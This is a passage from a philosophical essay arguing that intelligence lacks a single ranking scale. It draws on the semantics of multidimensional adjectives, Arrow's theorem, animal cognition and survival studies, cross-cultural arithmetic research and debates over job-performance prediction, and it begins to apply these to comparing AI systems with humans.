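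If a raven and a chimpanzee, or a nutcracker and a jay, are each really better at something, testing more animals won't settle which is more intelligent. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* quotes the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's remark that nobody would rank dolphins, moles, horses, bats and gibbons on a single scale of skill at moving. It adds that one can still measure speed or endurance, which matter when one animal chases another. A horse is clearly faster than a mole and clearly worse at digging, and no further measurement of either animal would establish which is better at moving.

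## What "more intelligent" means when there are several dimensions

Linguists and philosophers of language have tried to explain what words like "cleverer" mean when more than one ability counts. Their theories make the argument's fourth step more precise. That step concerns when there is a definite answer to whether x is more intelligent than y.

### Sue and Dick

In *A Semantics for Positive and Comparative Adjectives* (1980), the linguist Ewan Klein supposes for simplicity that cleverness has only two criteria, skill with numbers and skill with people. Sue is better with numbers, and Dick is better with people. "Sue is cleverer than Dick" is then true in a conversation where only skill with numbers matters and false in one where only skill with people matters. If both matter and the speakers have no accepted way to weigh one against the other, Klein holds that the sentence is neither true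 nor false, because the speakers could still settle on either criterion.

Of any two people, one is taller or they are the same height, but they may not be rankable in this way by cleverness. Klein calls adjectives like "tall" linear and adjectives like "clever" nonlinear.

It would be a mistake to call Sue and Dick equally clever, as another of Klein's examples shows. Jude is good at mental arithmetic and Mona at proof theory. If the only criterion is mathematical skill, neither is cleverer than the other. But Jude is cleverer if we count only arithmetic, and Mona is if we count only proofs. If two people are exactly the same height, no narrower criterion will make one of them taller. Any improvement would also break a real tie. If Jude and Mona were exactly level, the smallest improvement in Jude's arithmetic would make her cleverer than Mona, and few people would accept that.

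Frank Heny, another linguist, objected that speakers can't switch criteria within a sentence, so "Sue is clever, and so is Dick" ought to be false. Klein replies that a listener who knew them both would understand the speaker to mean that they are clever in different ways. The listener would not know how to answer if the speaker then asked which of them was cleverer.

What "clever" means on its own also depends on the group we are comparing against. A zoo visitor who calls Lana the chimpanzee clever normally means that she is clever for a chimp, not that she is cleverer than her keeper.

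### No answer, or a vague one

In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden instead think that comparisons like the one between Sue and Dick are vague, as "bald" is vague, and that we need not conclude that they have no answer.

Imagine a hundred versions of Sue, all slightly better than Dick with numbers. The first is hopeless with people, and each one after her is slightly better with people, until the last is as good as Dick. Dick is surely cleverer than the first Sue and less clever than the last, but nobody can say at which Sue the answer changes. Likewise, if a man loses one hair at a time, nobody can say exactly when he becomes bald.

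If the comparison is incomplete, the Sues in the middle of the line are not at least as clever as Dick, and he is not at least as clever as they are. If it is only vague, either Sue is at least as clever as Dick or Dick is at least as clever as Sue, but it is indeterminate which. D'Ambrosio and Hedden favour the second description, though their theory allows either. In their theory, the context fixes which dimensions matter and excludes some rules for aggregating them. A comparison is determinately true if it holds under every remaining rule, determinately false if it fails under every one, and otherwise neither.

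Klein's view is closer to this than his talk of missing truth values suggests. He adds a second stage in which we consider every way of making the criteria more precise. At that stage, "either Jude is as clever as Mona or she isn't" is true even when neither half is.

If the middle cases are vague, there can still always be an order of some kind, which might encourage a defender of the single-scale view. But on most theories of vagueness, no particular order is the correct one. The exception is epistemicism, which holds that even "bald" has a sharp boundary that nobody can discover. An epistemicist could believe in a true ranking of Sue and Dick, but could never find out what it was. This disagreement makes little difference to the fourth step of the argument, since all sides agree that nobody could establish an answer in the middle cases.

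### Three beings on three dimensions

The table gives invented scores out of ten for four beings. The last four columns show each being's total score, first with equal weights and then with one dimension counting double.

| Being | Memory for places | Verbal reasoning | Social understanding | Equal weights | Memory doubled | Verbal doubled | Social doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 27 | 21 | 24 |
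| B | 6 | 9 | 3 | 18 | 24 | 27 | 21 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 21 | 24 | 27 |
| D | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 28.5 | 38 | 38 | 38 |

D is best at everything, so it comes first under any weighting that gives each dimension positive weight. With equal weights, A, B and C tie. Of those three, A ranks highest if memory counts double, B if verbal reasoning does, and C if social understanding does.

Someone who distrusts weights could call one being more intelligent than another if it is ahead on more dimensions, but this rule can rank three beings in a circle. Suppose A beats B on memory and social understanding, B beats C on memory and verbal reasoning, and C beats A on verbal reasoning and social understanding. The rule then ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) recounts, the Marquis de Condorcet found the same problem in 1785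 among voters choosing between three candidates.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends far beyond majority voting. D'Ambrosio and Hedden adapt his theorem by replacing voters with dimensions and candidates with the things we compare. An aggregation rule then has to meet six conditions.

1. *Order only.* The rule uses nothing but the order of the beings on each dimension. If B's memory score rose from 6 to 8, B would still be between A and C, so the overall ranking would have to stay the same.
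2. *A proper ranking.* The result covers every pair and contains no circles.
3. *Unrestricted domain.* The rule gives a result for every possible set of profiles, however odd.
4. *Weak Pareto.* A being that is ahead on every dimension is ahead overall.
5. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The order of A and B depends only on how A and B stand on each dimension, and C makes no difference to it.
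6. *No dictator.* There is no single dimension on which being ahead always means being ahead overall.

With three or more beings and a finite number of dimensions, no rule meets all six conditions. The three beings in the table show most of the reason. Suppose some rule meets the first five conditions. In each pair among A, B and C, one being is ahead on two dimensions and the other on one. If the being ahead on two always ranked higher, the result would be the circle, which the second condition forbids. So in at least one pair, the being ahead on only one dimension must rank level or higher. Suppose this being is B, which ranks at least level with A because of its verbal reasoning alone.

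Another being, E, is better than B at everything. By the fourth condition E ranks above B, and B is at least level with A, so E ranks above A. E is better than A at verbal reasoning, because B was. But E's memory and social understanding could be better or worse than A's, since we know only that they are better than B's. The fifth condition means that B can't affect the order of E and A, so E's lead in verbal reasoning is enough to put it above A, whatever the other two dimensions show. Repeating the argument with other beings extends this result to every pair, which makes verbal reasoning a dictator. Someone with a tiny lead in it would outrank a person who was far better at everything else.

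If all six conditions governed the word "intelligent", we could say that one being was more intelligent than another in some respect, but never overall. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find that hard to believe, because people seem to make meaningful overall comparisons. So at least one condition must be rejected. They consider the fourth almost indisputable and the sixth reasonable for most adjectives, and they think the first two are the best candidates for rejection.

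### Ranking by dominance alone

The most cautious option is to leave some pairs unranked. Under the strong Pareto rule, x is at least as intelligent as y only if x is at least as good on every dimension. D then ranks above A, B and C, but the rule doesn't rank those three against each other.

This rule needs no weights, but it leaves many pairs unranked. Even among people, whose abilities tend to go together, dominance is uncommon, and each extra test makes it rarer. D'Ambrosio and Hedden doubt that ordinary comparisons leave so many pairs unranked.

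The philosopher Ruth Chang has challenged dominance itself, arguing that improving something in one respect can make it worse overall. In her examples, extra pleasure can unbalance a life, and a philosopher can have too much of one kind of raw talent. Solomon Shereshevsky, whom the Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied for decades, may be an example in the case of intelligence. He could recall long lists of words years later, but the amount of detail he remembered made it hard for him to follow the gist of a story.

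In *Dimensions of value*, Hedden and Muñoz (2023) answer Chang by revising the list of dimensions. Suppose one life scores 50 for both pleasure and meaning, and another scores 100 for pleasure and 50 for meaning. If the second is worse because it is lopsided, then balance matters and can be scored as a third dimension, for instance as minus twice the gap between pleasure and meaning. The lives then score (50, 50, 0) and (100, 50, −100), so the second no longer dominates the first. Similarly, Shereshevsky did not dominate someone with an ordinary memory who understood stories better than he did.

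That seems right for Shereshevsky, but the reply makes it easy to deny any case of dominance we dislike by inventing a dimension on which the winner loses. A new dimension should be an ability that someone could test, such as following a story, and "balance" by itself isn't one.

A less drastic approach, which the economist Amartya Sen developed in his work on inequality, ranks one thing above another when it scores higher under every reasonable weighting. Suppose everyone accepts that each of the three dimensions should count for at least a quarter of the total. A being with scores of 8, 8 and 6 doesn't dominate C, which has 9 for social understanding, but it ranks above C because it leads by 7 to 6.75 even under the weighting most favourable to C. A, B and C remain unranked, because doubling the weight of one dimension gives it half the total and the other two a quarter each, which still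 meets the minimum. This approach matches D'Ambrosio and Hedden's account of determinate truth. It also supplies the looser version of the fourth step that seemed necessary for a machine that beats every human at 999 tasks out of a thousand, but it doesn't determine which weightings are reasonable.

### Counting the dimensions each being wins

A stranger option is to accept that comparisons can go round in a circle. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that if only order counts, majority rule is the only rule that works for all profiles, treats all dimensions alike, treats all the things compared alike, and lets any improvement break a tie. A few philosophers, including Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin, argue that "better than" can be circular.

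Circles aren't very common. If three beings have random, unrelated rankings on three dimensions, majority rule produces a circle in 12 of the 216 possible cases, or about 6 per cent. But when one occurs, nobody comes first. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In a knockout contest where A meets B first, A wins that round and then loses to C. If B meets C first, B wins that round and then loses to A. The last to enter always wins, so the result depends on the order of the contests and not on intelligence.

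D'Ambrosio and Hedden have a more basic objection to May's argument. Voters should count equally because that is fair to them, but fairness gives us no reason to weight dimensions such as spatial memory equally. Equal treatment is also hard to define for dimensions. The mathematical skill that Jude and Mona share can count as one dimension, or as two if we separate arithmetic from proofs. Splitting it doubles its weight in the comparison, although nobody's abilities have changed.

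### Adding and multiplying

The other promising way to avoid Arrow's result is to use more information than rankings. If we know how far A leads B on each dimension, and how a lead in memory compares with a lead in verbal reasoning, we can add up weighted scores as in the table. This satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except the first. Schools do this when they combine exam and coursework marks.

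It is hard to compare a lead on one test with a lead on another. Suppose the memory test awards one point for each place remembered, and another researcher awards two. The memory scores become 18 for A, 12 for B and 6 for C, and A now wins with "equal" weights. Doubling the points has the same effect as doubling the weight, so a plain sum always includes weights through its units. D'Ambrosio and Hedden note that choosing to add the scores settles only the form of the rule and leaves infinitely many choices of weights.

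Multiplying the scores avoids the problem of units, because doubling everyone's memory score doubles every product and leaves the order unchanged. A, B and C tie again, at 162 each. Products favour even profiles, so a being with 6 on every dimension, whose sum is also 18, comes ahead of all three with 216. Hedden and Muñoz describe another rule that favours even profiles, which adds the square roots of the scores. Under that rule, scores of 49 and 49 total 14, while scores of 100 and 0 total 10. Anyone who thinks that an all-rounder is more intelligent than a specialist with the same sum of scores has a reason to prefer such rules.

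But products need a true zero on each dimension. If we move the zero of the memory scale by adding 10 to everyone's score, the products become 342 for A, 432 for B and 702 for C, and the tie disappears. A true zero causes a different problem. A nutcracker presumably scores zero for verbal reasoning, so its product is zero however good its memory is, and two nutcrackers would tie even if one were far better at everything else. Products also need weights, which are applied as exponents. Squaring the memory scores, for example, puts A first with 1,458, ahead of B with 972 and C with 486.

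### Grades and passes

Grades carry less information than amounts but more than rankings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rule that ranks each thing by its middle grade satisfies the other conditions of Arrow's theorem when the number of voters is odd. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem does not cover grading.

The graders have to mean the same thing by each grade, though, or a result closely related to Arrow's applies. For dimensions of intelligence, this would mean that "excellent" memory and "excellent" verbal reasoning are equally high. Among people, we could call anyone in the top tenth on a dimension excellent. But a chimpanzee that is excellent at tool use by chimpanzee standards may be poor by human ones, so comparing species requires some other standard, and no obvious one exists.

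According to D'Ambrosio and Hedden, the linguist Galit Sassoon has proposed that people call someone "intelligent" if that person reaches a pass mark on enough dimensions. They call someone "healthy" if the person passes on every dimension of health, and "sick" if the person has any one of the relevant problems. Sassoon tentatively extends this to comparisons, so that x is at least as intelligent as y if x passes on at least as many dimensions.

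This rule is plausible for "intelligent", since we call people intelligent even when they are very bad at something, usually without adding up any scores. But it fails for "more intelligent". If the pass mark is 5, a being that scores 6 on all three dimensions passes three times, and so does D. The rule would count them as equally intelligent even though D scores 3.5 points higher on each dimension. D'Ambrosio and Hedden point out that any rule of this kind violates the weak Pareto condition, which is the hardest of Arrow's conditions to give up.

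### When the scales are of different kinds

The dimensions so far have all had the same kind of scale, but real tests of intelligence rarely do. The length of the longest route an animal can remember has a true zero. A standardised verbal test has equal steps at best, and a keeper's ranking of animals by social tact gives only their order.

Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, discuss a theorem by the mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya about mixtures like this. She divides the dimensions into groups, so that scores in different groups are not comparable. Her conditions resemble Arrow's, but she adds that tiny changes in scores should not cause sudden jumps in the ranking. The only rules that meet her other conditions are those under which one group decides everything and the remaining dimensions don't even break ties.

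Both obvious repairs have problems. Reducing every dimension to a ranking would lose the fact that one animal remembers a route ten times as long as another's. We could instead turn the keeper's ranking into numbers by giving each animal a point for every animal below it. But then two neighbours would go from one point apart to six if five new animals were ranked between them, even though neither had changed.

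Hedden and Nebel think the theorem depends on a confusion about numbers. Suppose one table lists the longest routes that three animals can remember as 2, 4 and 6, and another lists them as 4, 8 and 12. The second researcher may have measured in half-kilometres, or the animals in the second table may really remember routes twice as long. A change of units should not affect the overall ranking, but a real doubling of memory might, because the gaps in memory have grown while the gaps in social tact have not. Khmelnitskaya's framework doesn't distinguish the two cases, so it requires the same ranking in both. If we write "2 km" instead of "2", that requirement is much less plausible, and many rules for ranking the animals overall become possible.

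One rule for combining dimensions is to choose a reference amount for each, such as a kilometre of route, express every standing relative to it, and add up the results. Hedden and Nebel offer this only to show that a rule can exist, and they accept that it may be indeterminate which rule a concept follows. Their solution removes the objection that overall comparisons are impossible, but it doesn't settle the question of weights, such as whether a kilometre of remembered route should count for as much as ten points on a verbal test.

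### Whether lopsided profiles are too rare to matter

Someone could instead give up Arrow's third condition and require a rule to work only for profiles that occur. D'Ambrosio and Hedden mention this option for "intelligent" in particular, suggesting that a person with extremely high verbal intelligence and extremely poor spatial reasoning may be quite unlikely, so it might not matter if a rule didn't cover such a person.

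For people, the positive manifold gives this some support. If verbal and spatial scores follow a normal distribution and correlate at 0.3, about one person in 19,000 would score above 130 on the verbal test and below 70 on the spatial one, on an IQ-style scale. With no correlation, it would be about one in 1,900. Even at the lower rate, there would be several hundred thousand such people in the world.

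The correlation between human abilities also makes majority rule less likely to produce a circular ranking. If two of three dimensions put everyone in the same order, majority rule follows that order and no circle can arise. Human abilities don't agree nearly that closely, but they agree more than unrelated abilities would.

Leaving out extreme profiles doesn't remove the difficulty, however. If A scores 6.1, 5.9 and 6.0, B scores 6.0, 6.1 and 5.9, and C scores 5.9, 6.0 and 6.1, none of the three profiles is lopsided, but majority rule still produces the same circle as before. The circle depends only on the order of the scores on each dimension. Because the three beings are so similar, though, it hardly matters which comes first. D'Ambrosio and Hedden concede that Arrow's result survives under several weaker versions of the third condition.

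Hedden and Nebel warn that restricting the domain may be a "Pyrrhic victory". Even if we consider only the profiles that beings actually have, a similar impossibility arises when the beings are varied enough and the ranking depends only on their standings on the dimensions. They allow that the dimensions of some concepts may be linked in ways that prevent this much variety. Human intelligence probably has such links, since many abilities may draw on the same processes of attention.

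Those links come from how human minds work and develop, and a bird or a machine may not share them. Profiles as lopsided as those of the nutcracker and Deep Blue would be very unusual in a person, so a rule that works only for human-like profiles can't rank either of them.

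## Why different abilities count in different settings

The argument's third step is that no weighting of abilities is right in every context. People support this claim with very different kinds of evidence, partly because "context" can mean three things.

A setting can mean the purpose of the person making the comparison. A captain who needs a navigator and a publisher who needs an editor might interview the same two applicants and rank them in opposite orders, without either being wrong. Klein's Sue and Dick, one better with numbers and the other with people, are another example.

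"Context" can also mean the environment in which an ability is used, which affects how much the ability helps even if nobody is making a comparison. For example, a good memory for where it hid seeds helps a bird more where snow covers the ground for months than where it can find seeds all year.

"Setting" can also mean the test situation. A girl may add up prices perfectly at a vegetable stall and then fail similar sums in a classroom. Someone who sees only the classroom test will underestimate her.

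Only the purpose of the comparison directly affects how much weight each ability gets. Height is an advantage in basketball and a disadvantage in a submarine, but the setting doesn't change which of two people is taller. Similarly, a defender of the single scale can agree that intelligence is more useful in some environments than in others and still deny that the environment affects who is more intelligent. Much of the evidence about context concerns only what intelligence is good for, which is a separate question from what counts as intelligence.

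### Survival in the wild

Biologists can study how useful an ability is by testing wild animals and then seeing which live longest. African striped mice are good subjects because they must survive a dry summer with little food before they can breed. Rochais, Schradin and Pillay (2023), in *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, tested 143 mice in a South African nature reserve and recorded how long each survived between January and mid-July. In the table, p is the probability of finding a relationship at least that strong by chance if none existed.

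| Task | Mice in the survival analysis | Mice that did better at the task | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing open a door to get back to the nest | 135 | lived longer | 0.037 |
| Going round a transparent barrier to reach food | 31 | lived longer | 0.033 |
| Pulling lids off wells to reach food | 141 | died sooner | 0.045 |
| Switching doors after the usual one was locked | 40 | lived longer, if male | 0.044 |

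Two tests of problem solving gave opposite results. Rochais and colleagues suggest that the mice that opened the most lids may have been bolder, and that bold mice take more risks when they look for food. If so, the lid test measures temperament more than ability. But a mouse that works out how to remove a lid is using information to get what it wants, so by the working definition its success counts towards its intelligence even if it dies young.

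None of these results is strong. The analysis covers 24 possible relationships, including separate effects of sex, age and weight. Four look significant, when chance alone would produce about one, but none of the four would remain significant after a standard correction for running so many tests. The result for the escape door also depends on very few animals, because all 135 mice opened the door and only 13 ever failed at a first attempt.

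Rochais and colleagues found that a combined score from all the tasks was unrelated to survival (p = 0.52), and they conclude that specific abilities matter for survival and general intelligence does not. But the first component explained only 20.4 per cent of the variance in six measures, so the average correlation between them was at most about 0.04. The combined score therefore hardly measured anything general, and its failure to predict survival is weak evidence about whether a real general ability would help.

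*Seasonal variation in reversal learning reveals greater female cognitive flexibility* reports that, in earlier work on the same population, females survived better if they were quicker to notice a predator, and males if they had better spatial memory. One possible reason is that males more often leave home and have to learn their way around new territory. If both findings hold up, the best test for predicting survival depends on the mouse's sex, even within one desert.

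The evidence is better for mountain chickadees, small songbirds of western North America that hide tens of thousands of food items every autumn. In 2024 Joseph Welklin and colleagues reported on 227 wild chickadees whose spatial memory they had tested with feeders that opened only for particular birds. Birds that visited fewer wrong feeders before going to their own lived longer. According to *Small scale, elevation- and environmental-related differences in life history strategies*, spatial memory predicts a long life particularly at high elevations, where winters are harsher. Chickadees in harsher places also store more food (*What's in a mate?*).

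*How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* explains that physical differences confused earlier comparisons between species that store food and species that don't. Comparing chickadees with other chickadees avoids this problem. Chickadees at high and low elevations have nearly the same bodies and way of life, so winter is a more likely explanation for any difference between them.

A harsh winter doesn't make spatial memory more valuable for every bird, though. Great tits do not store food, and *Great tits who remember more accurately have difficulty forgetting* finds no difference in memory accuracy between those at high and low elevations. It also finds that the birds that remembered one food location most accurately had more trouble learning a new one, because the old memory interfered. This interference probably matters little to a bird whose seeds stay where it hid them, but it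 could matter a lot to one whose food moves.

Laboratory experiments have found that better learning can come with a different kind of disadvantage in some settings. In 2003, Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki reported that fruit flies they had bred for better learning over many generations produced larvae that competed less well when food was scarce.

All of these studies measure usefulness. They support the claim that animals have several abilities that can vary separately, because a single ability could hardly lengthen life when measured by one task and shorten it when measured by another, unless the lid test really measured boldness. They don't establish which abilities should count in a ranking. Someone might rank chickadees by how well they survive, how well they learn in general, or how closely they resemble people, and each ranking would need different tests. *Demonstrating the reproductive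 consequences of cognition* draws this kind of contrast between comparative psychologists, who want to know which other species can open a box as a human does, and behavioural ecologists, who want to know why a particular ability evolved and so need tests that resemble the animal's own life.

### How a fool would do it

A well-known example of a test that hid people's ability comes from Liberia. In the 1960s the psychologist Michael Cole and his colleagues studied the Kpelle, who were mostly rice farmers. The researchers showed adults about twenty familiar objects, including foods and tools, and asked them to group the ones that belonged together. Western psychologists expected an intelligent adult to sort by category, with the foods in one pile and the tools in another. The farmers tended to sort by use instead, putting a knife with an orange, for instance, because the knife cuts the orange.

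Joseph Glick, a member of the team, later described an experimenter losing patience. The farmers had often explained that a wise man would sort the objects their way, so the experimenter finally asked how a fool would do it. The farmers then made neat piles, with the foods in one and the tools in another.

This report of some interviews shows that at least some Kpelle adults could sort by category and had taken the question to be about good sense, though it doesn't measure how many could. A psychologist who recorded only their first answer would have given them a low score for an ability they had.

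Cole's team also looked for tasks that the Kpelle farmers had practised. One was estimating how many cups of rice a bowl held, which the farmers often needed to do when trading. They were much more accurate at it than Americans. It would be rash to conclude from this that Americans can't estimate quantities, and just as rash to draw a general conclusion about the farmers from the sorting task.

The sorting experiment supports the third step less than people often suppose. If the farmers could sort either way, their failure on the first try was a fault in the measurement, and a better test would have corrected it without changing the weights. The experiment is more relevant to the weights because the farmers and the psychologists disagreed about which way of sorting was intelligent, and further testing of the farmers could not have settled this.

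### Sums at the stall and sums at school

In 1985 Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann published a study of five children, aged 9 to 15, who sold things on the streets of Recife, Brazil. Posing as customers, the researchers asked what purchases would cost. The children got 98 per cent of the answers right. In a later formal test using similar numbers, the same children solved 74 per cent of the word problems and only 37 per cent of the sums given without any context.

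One twelve-year-old sold coconuts for 35 cruzeiros each. To find the price of four, he started from 105 for three, added 35 for the last one and got 140. When he worked out 35 times 4 on paper, he got 200. He multiplied 5 by 4 and carried the 2 correctly, but then added it to the 3 before multiplying by 4. The method he used when selling coconuts would have exposed the mistake, but he didn't use it to check his written answer.

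Five children are too few for a general conclusion. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, surveyed 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, and 471 schoolchildren in Delhi with no experience of selling. In the markets, undercover customers asked for awkward amounts, such as 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilo and 1.4 kilos of onions at 15. The child had to find both prices, add them to get 37 rupees, and give change from a 200-rupee note. In Kolkata, at least 95 per cent of the children got each sale right within two tries, but only 32 per cent could do a written division of the kind taught in the fourth year of school.

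The table gives results from Delhi. The last row comes from a later group of children.

| Task | Market children correct | Schoolchildren correct |
|---|---|---|
| Three sales, real for market children and pretend for schoolchildren | 96–99% | 51–69% |
| Hypothetical sales, with paper allowed | 76% | 96% |
| Written division | 15% | 56% |
| Word problem about buying vegetables, without paper | 36% | 1% |

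The researchers tested several explanations for the gap. Paying market children for correct answers didn't improve their scores, and neither did encouraging them or starting with market questions to put them at ease. Market children who still went to school did much better at abstract problems than those who had left, but no better at the word problem about vegetables.

The study's title slightly overstates its findings. The schoolchildren solved 96 per cent of the hypothetical sales when they had paper, more than the market children did. They could apply school arithmetic to market problems, but too slowly to be much use in a real market. Many of them worked out 24 times 8 by writing down eight 24s and adding them up. Market children often split a hard sum into easy ones, working out 11 times 43 as 10 times 43 plus 43.

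Changing only the wording of a problem also had a much smaller effect than the table might suggest. Banerjee and colleagues gave children spoken sums with the same numbers, randomly assigning each child to hear them as bare arithmetic or as part of a concrete situation. Market children got 72 per cent right with the situation and 64 per cent without it, while schoolchildren got 73 per cent with it and 78 per cent without it. The larger gaps in the table probably come mostly from the methods the children had learned and how quickly they could use them.

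The Kpelle farmer could sort the objects either way, but many of the market children hadn't mastered written division, and most of the schoolchildren couldn't keep a long calculation in their heads. "Arithmetic" covers at least two abilities, and each group was ahead in one. We can't tell from the study whether working in a market caused the difference, because the two groups also differed in other ways. For example, the schoolchildren had completed about one more year of school on average.

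In a 2001 study, Robert Sternberg and colleagues tested how well 85 children in a village in western Kenya knew local herbal medicines, including which herb to use for an illness and how to use it. Children who knew more about the herbs did no better on tests of academic ability, and on some they did significantly worse. The researchers suggested that some families put more effort into schooling and others into the skills that children would need in the village.

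Knowledge of herbs and vocabulary, which IQ tests have included for about a century, are open to the same reasonable objection, that they are knowledge rather than intelligence and that the results show only how children have spent their time. If vocabulary counts as a sign of intelligence because bright children pick up words easily, then knowledge of herbs should count for the same reason in a place where every child hears about herbs. Test designers have to decide which knowledge to include, and the right choice depends on where the children live and what the test is for.

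### One test for most jobs

The single-scale view has its best evidence in predicting who will do well at ordinary work, which is what most people who rank adults by ability want to know. In *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, Schmidt and Hunter (1998) summarised 85 years of research on hiring and estimated that scores on general mental ability tests correlate at 0.51 with later job performance. At that correlation, the applicant with the higher score would be the better worker in about 67 per cent of random pairs.

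That figure is for jobs of medium complexity, which made up 62 per cent of the total. It comes from a database of more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. The correlation was positive at every level, rising from 0.23 for completely unskilled work to 0.40 for semi-skilled work and 0.58 for professional and managerial work.

Schmidt and Hunter also explained why psychologists had once believed something much closer to the third step. From the 1930s to the 1970s, most psychologists who studied hiring thought that a test's value depended on subtle features of each workplace, because the same test seemed to work in one firm and fail in another. But a typical study had only 40 to 70 workers. If the real correlation were 0.25 everywhere, the correlations found in studies of 50 workers would usually range from about −0.03 to 0.49 by chance. When Schmidt and Hunter combined the studies and allowed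 for this chance variation, most of the apparent differences between workplaces disappeared.

Anyone who relies on context to explain results can easily mistake differences between small studies for differences between settings. This may have happened with the striped mice.

### The argument over 0.51

The figure of 0.51 depends on a correction for range restriction. If a firm hires only people with high test scores, its employees' scores will all be similar, and the correlation with performance will look weaker among them than among all the applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards.

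In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2021), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued that researchers had been correcting too much for the narrower spread of test scores among people who are hired. When a firm hires the top half of applicants on a test, the spread shrinks to about 60 per cent of what it was, which calls for a large correction. But most studies test employees whom the firm hired in some other way, such as by interview. In those studies the spread stays at 90 per cent or more, unless the firm turned away at least nine in ten applicants or its method correlated with the test at more than 0.5. Researchers had been applying the large correction from the first kind of study to both kinds.

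Without that correction, the estimate for general ability fell from 0.51 to 0.31. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues ranked structured interviews first, at 0.42, followed by tests of job knowledge, at 0.40. Measures designed for a specific job generally did better than measures of general traits. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) puts the estimate for general ability lower still, at 0.22 for studies from this century. At that level, the higher scorer would be the better worker in about 57 per cent of random pairs.

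The new estimates greatly affect how much weight an employer should give to general ability. Sackett and colleagues combined it with five other measures, including interviews and tests of integrity. Leaving out general ability reduced the correlation with job performance from 0.66 to 0.46 under the older estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 under the new ones. The correlation between ability tests and performance also varied between settings, and was as low as 0.13 near the bottom of the usual range.

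Cucina and Hayes (2023) made two main objections in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*. One was that studies of applicants and studies of existing employees had found almost the same correlations before any correction, 0.23 and 0.21, which suggests that the range of ability was about equally restricted in both. The other was that most of the low correlations relied on supervisors' ratings, which may reflect how well a supervisor likes or knows a worker. In one set of older studies, general ability correlated at 0.27 with supervisors' ratings but at 0.49 with hands-on tests, in which an observer watches people do the work.

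Sackett and colleagues had already cautioned that hands-on tests show what people can do when they try their hardest for a short time, while ratings reflect what they do from day to day. Cucina and Hayes doubt this, because people who know that their results are only for research may not try their hardest. Sackett and colleagues do accept that general ability is the best available predictor of success in training, though researchers still need to recheck the old estimates for that. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), a reply to other critics, they argue that range restriction would be large only in uncommon settings. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, trace some of the overestimate to another cause, the use of national figures for the spread of scores instead of figures for local applicants. The dispute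 continues in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, by Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025).

Sackett's side seems right that one large correction should not apply to every study, but that doesn't prove the right correction is zero. Cucina and Hayes seem right that ratings miss part of what makes a good worker, but neither ratings nor hands-on tests are the true measure of performance for every employer. Someone hiring a technician to repair radios in an emergency should probably care most about the hands-on result, while someone hiring for a small team that has to work together for years has good reason to care about the ratings as well. Part of the disagreement over how well general ability predicts performance is therefore about what an employer should want, which more data can't settle.

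### Stable rankings and changing weights

Even the lowest of these estimates is above zero, so general ability appears to help at least a little in most jobs. A defender of the single scale can also argue that it helps managers more than unskilled workers because, like height, it may be one quantity that is more useful in some places than in others, and the hiring data don't rule this out.

But the data don't show that different jobs need the same abilities in similar proportions either. Because people's abilities tend to go together, a general test would predict performance in two jobs even if they needed entirely different abilities. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.3. One employer counts only the first five tests, and another counts only the last five. The two total scores still correlate at 0.68, so the employers would put a random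 pair of applicants in the same order about 74 per cent of the time.

The objection based on job performance is therefore partly right. Among people, a large change in the weights often changes the ranking only modestly, so the third step matters less for comparing two job applicants than its wording suggests. It still matters for the one pair in four that the two employers would rank differently, and it matters most for people with uneven abilities, such as a child who works in a market and calculates prices quickly but can't do long division.

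The reassurance also depends entirely on abilities being correlated, which may not be true of birds and machines. If scores on the ten tests were unrelated, the two employers' totals would be unrelated too, and the employers would rank a random pair the same way only half the time, as expected by chance.

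## Ranking AI systems against humans

Abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines, so the weights we give them could matter much more when we compare a machine with a person than when we compare two people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the weights matter so much that we should resist asking whether the machine or the person is smarter. Their case rests on three claims, and one can accept some without the others.

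- "Human-level" is a poor standard, because it shifts, it is vague and it favours one species.
- Any overall score has a rival that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.
- AI is a "strange intelligence", with combinations of strengths and weaknesses that people rarely have. A bizarre mistake therefore doesn't refute a system's general ability, and one brilliant score doesn't prove it.

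### The trouble with "human-level"

The standard for machine intelligence has moved. People stopped treating chess as a test of intellect once machines won at it, and something similar has happened with much broader systems. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, thinks he would probably have called today's models artificial general intelligence (AGI) if he had seen them seven years ago, according to the AI news site The Decoder. He now says they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

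People can have good reasons to change a standard. Chess was only a proxy for general intelligence. Many people expected that a machine would need abilities useful elsewhere to beat Kasparov, but Deep Blue beat him without them. Doctors likewise stop using a blood test if it turns out to miss the disease, without concluding that the disease isn't real. The history of chess therefore leaves open whether a better test could measure general intelligence. Vinyals's case is harder to explain this way, because he was judging whole systems rather than their results on one test.

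Vagueness is a weaker objection to ranking AI systems against humans, because some cases are still clear on D'Ambrosio and Hedden's account of vague comparisons. Deep Blue was below human level unless chess counts for nearly everything, and I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine would be above it. Vagueness makes the ranking unclear only for systems that are better than humans in many respects and worse in many others, though these include every system that people now argue about.

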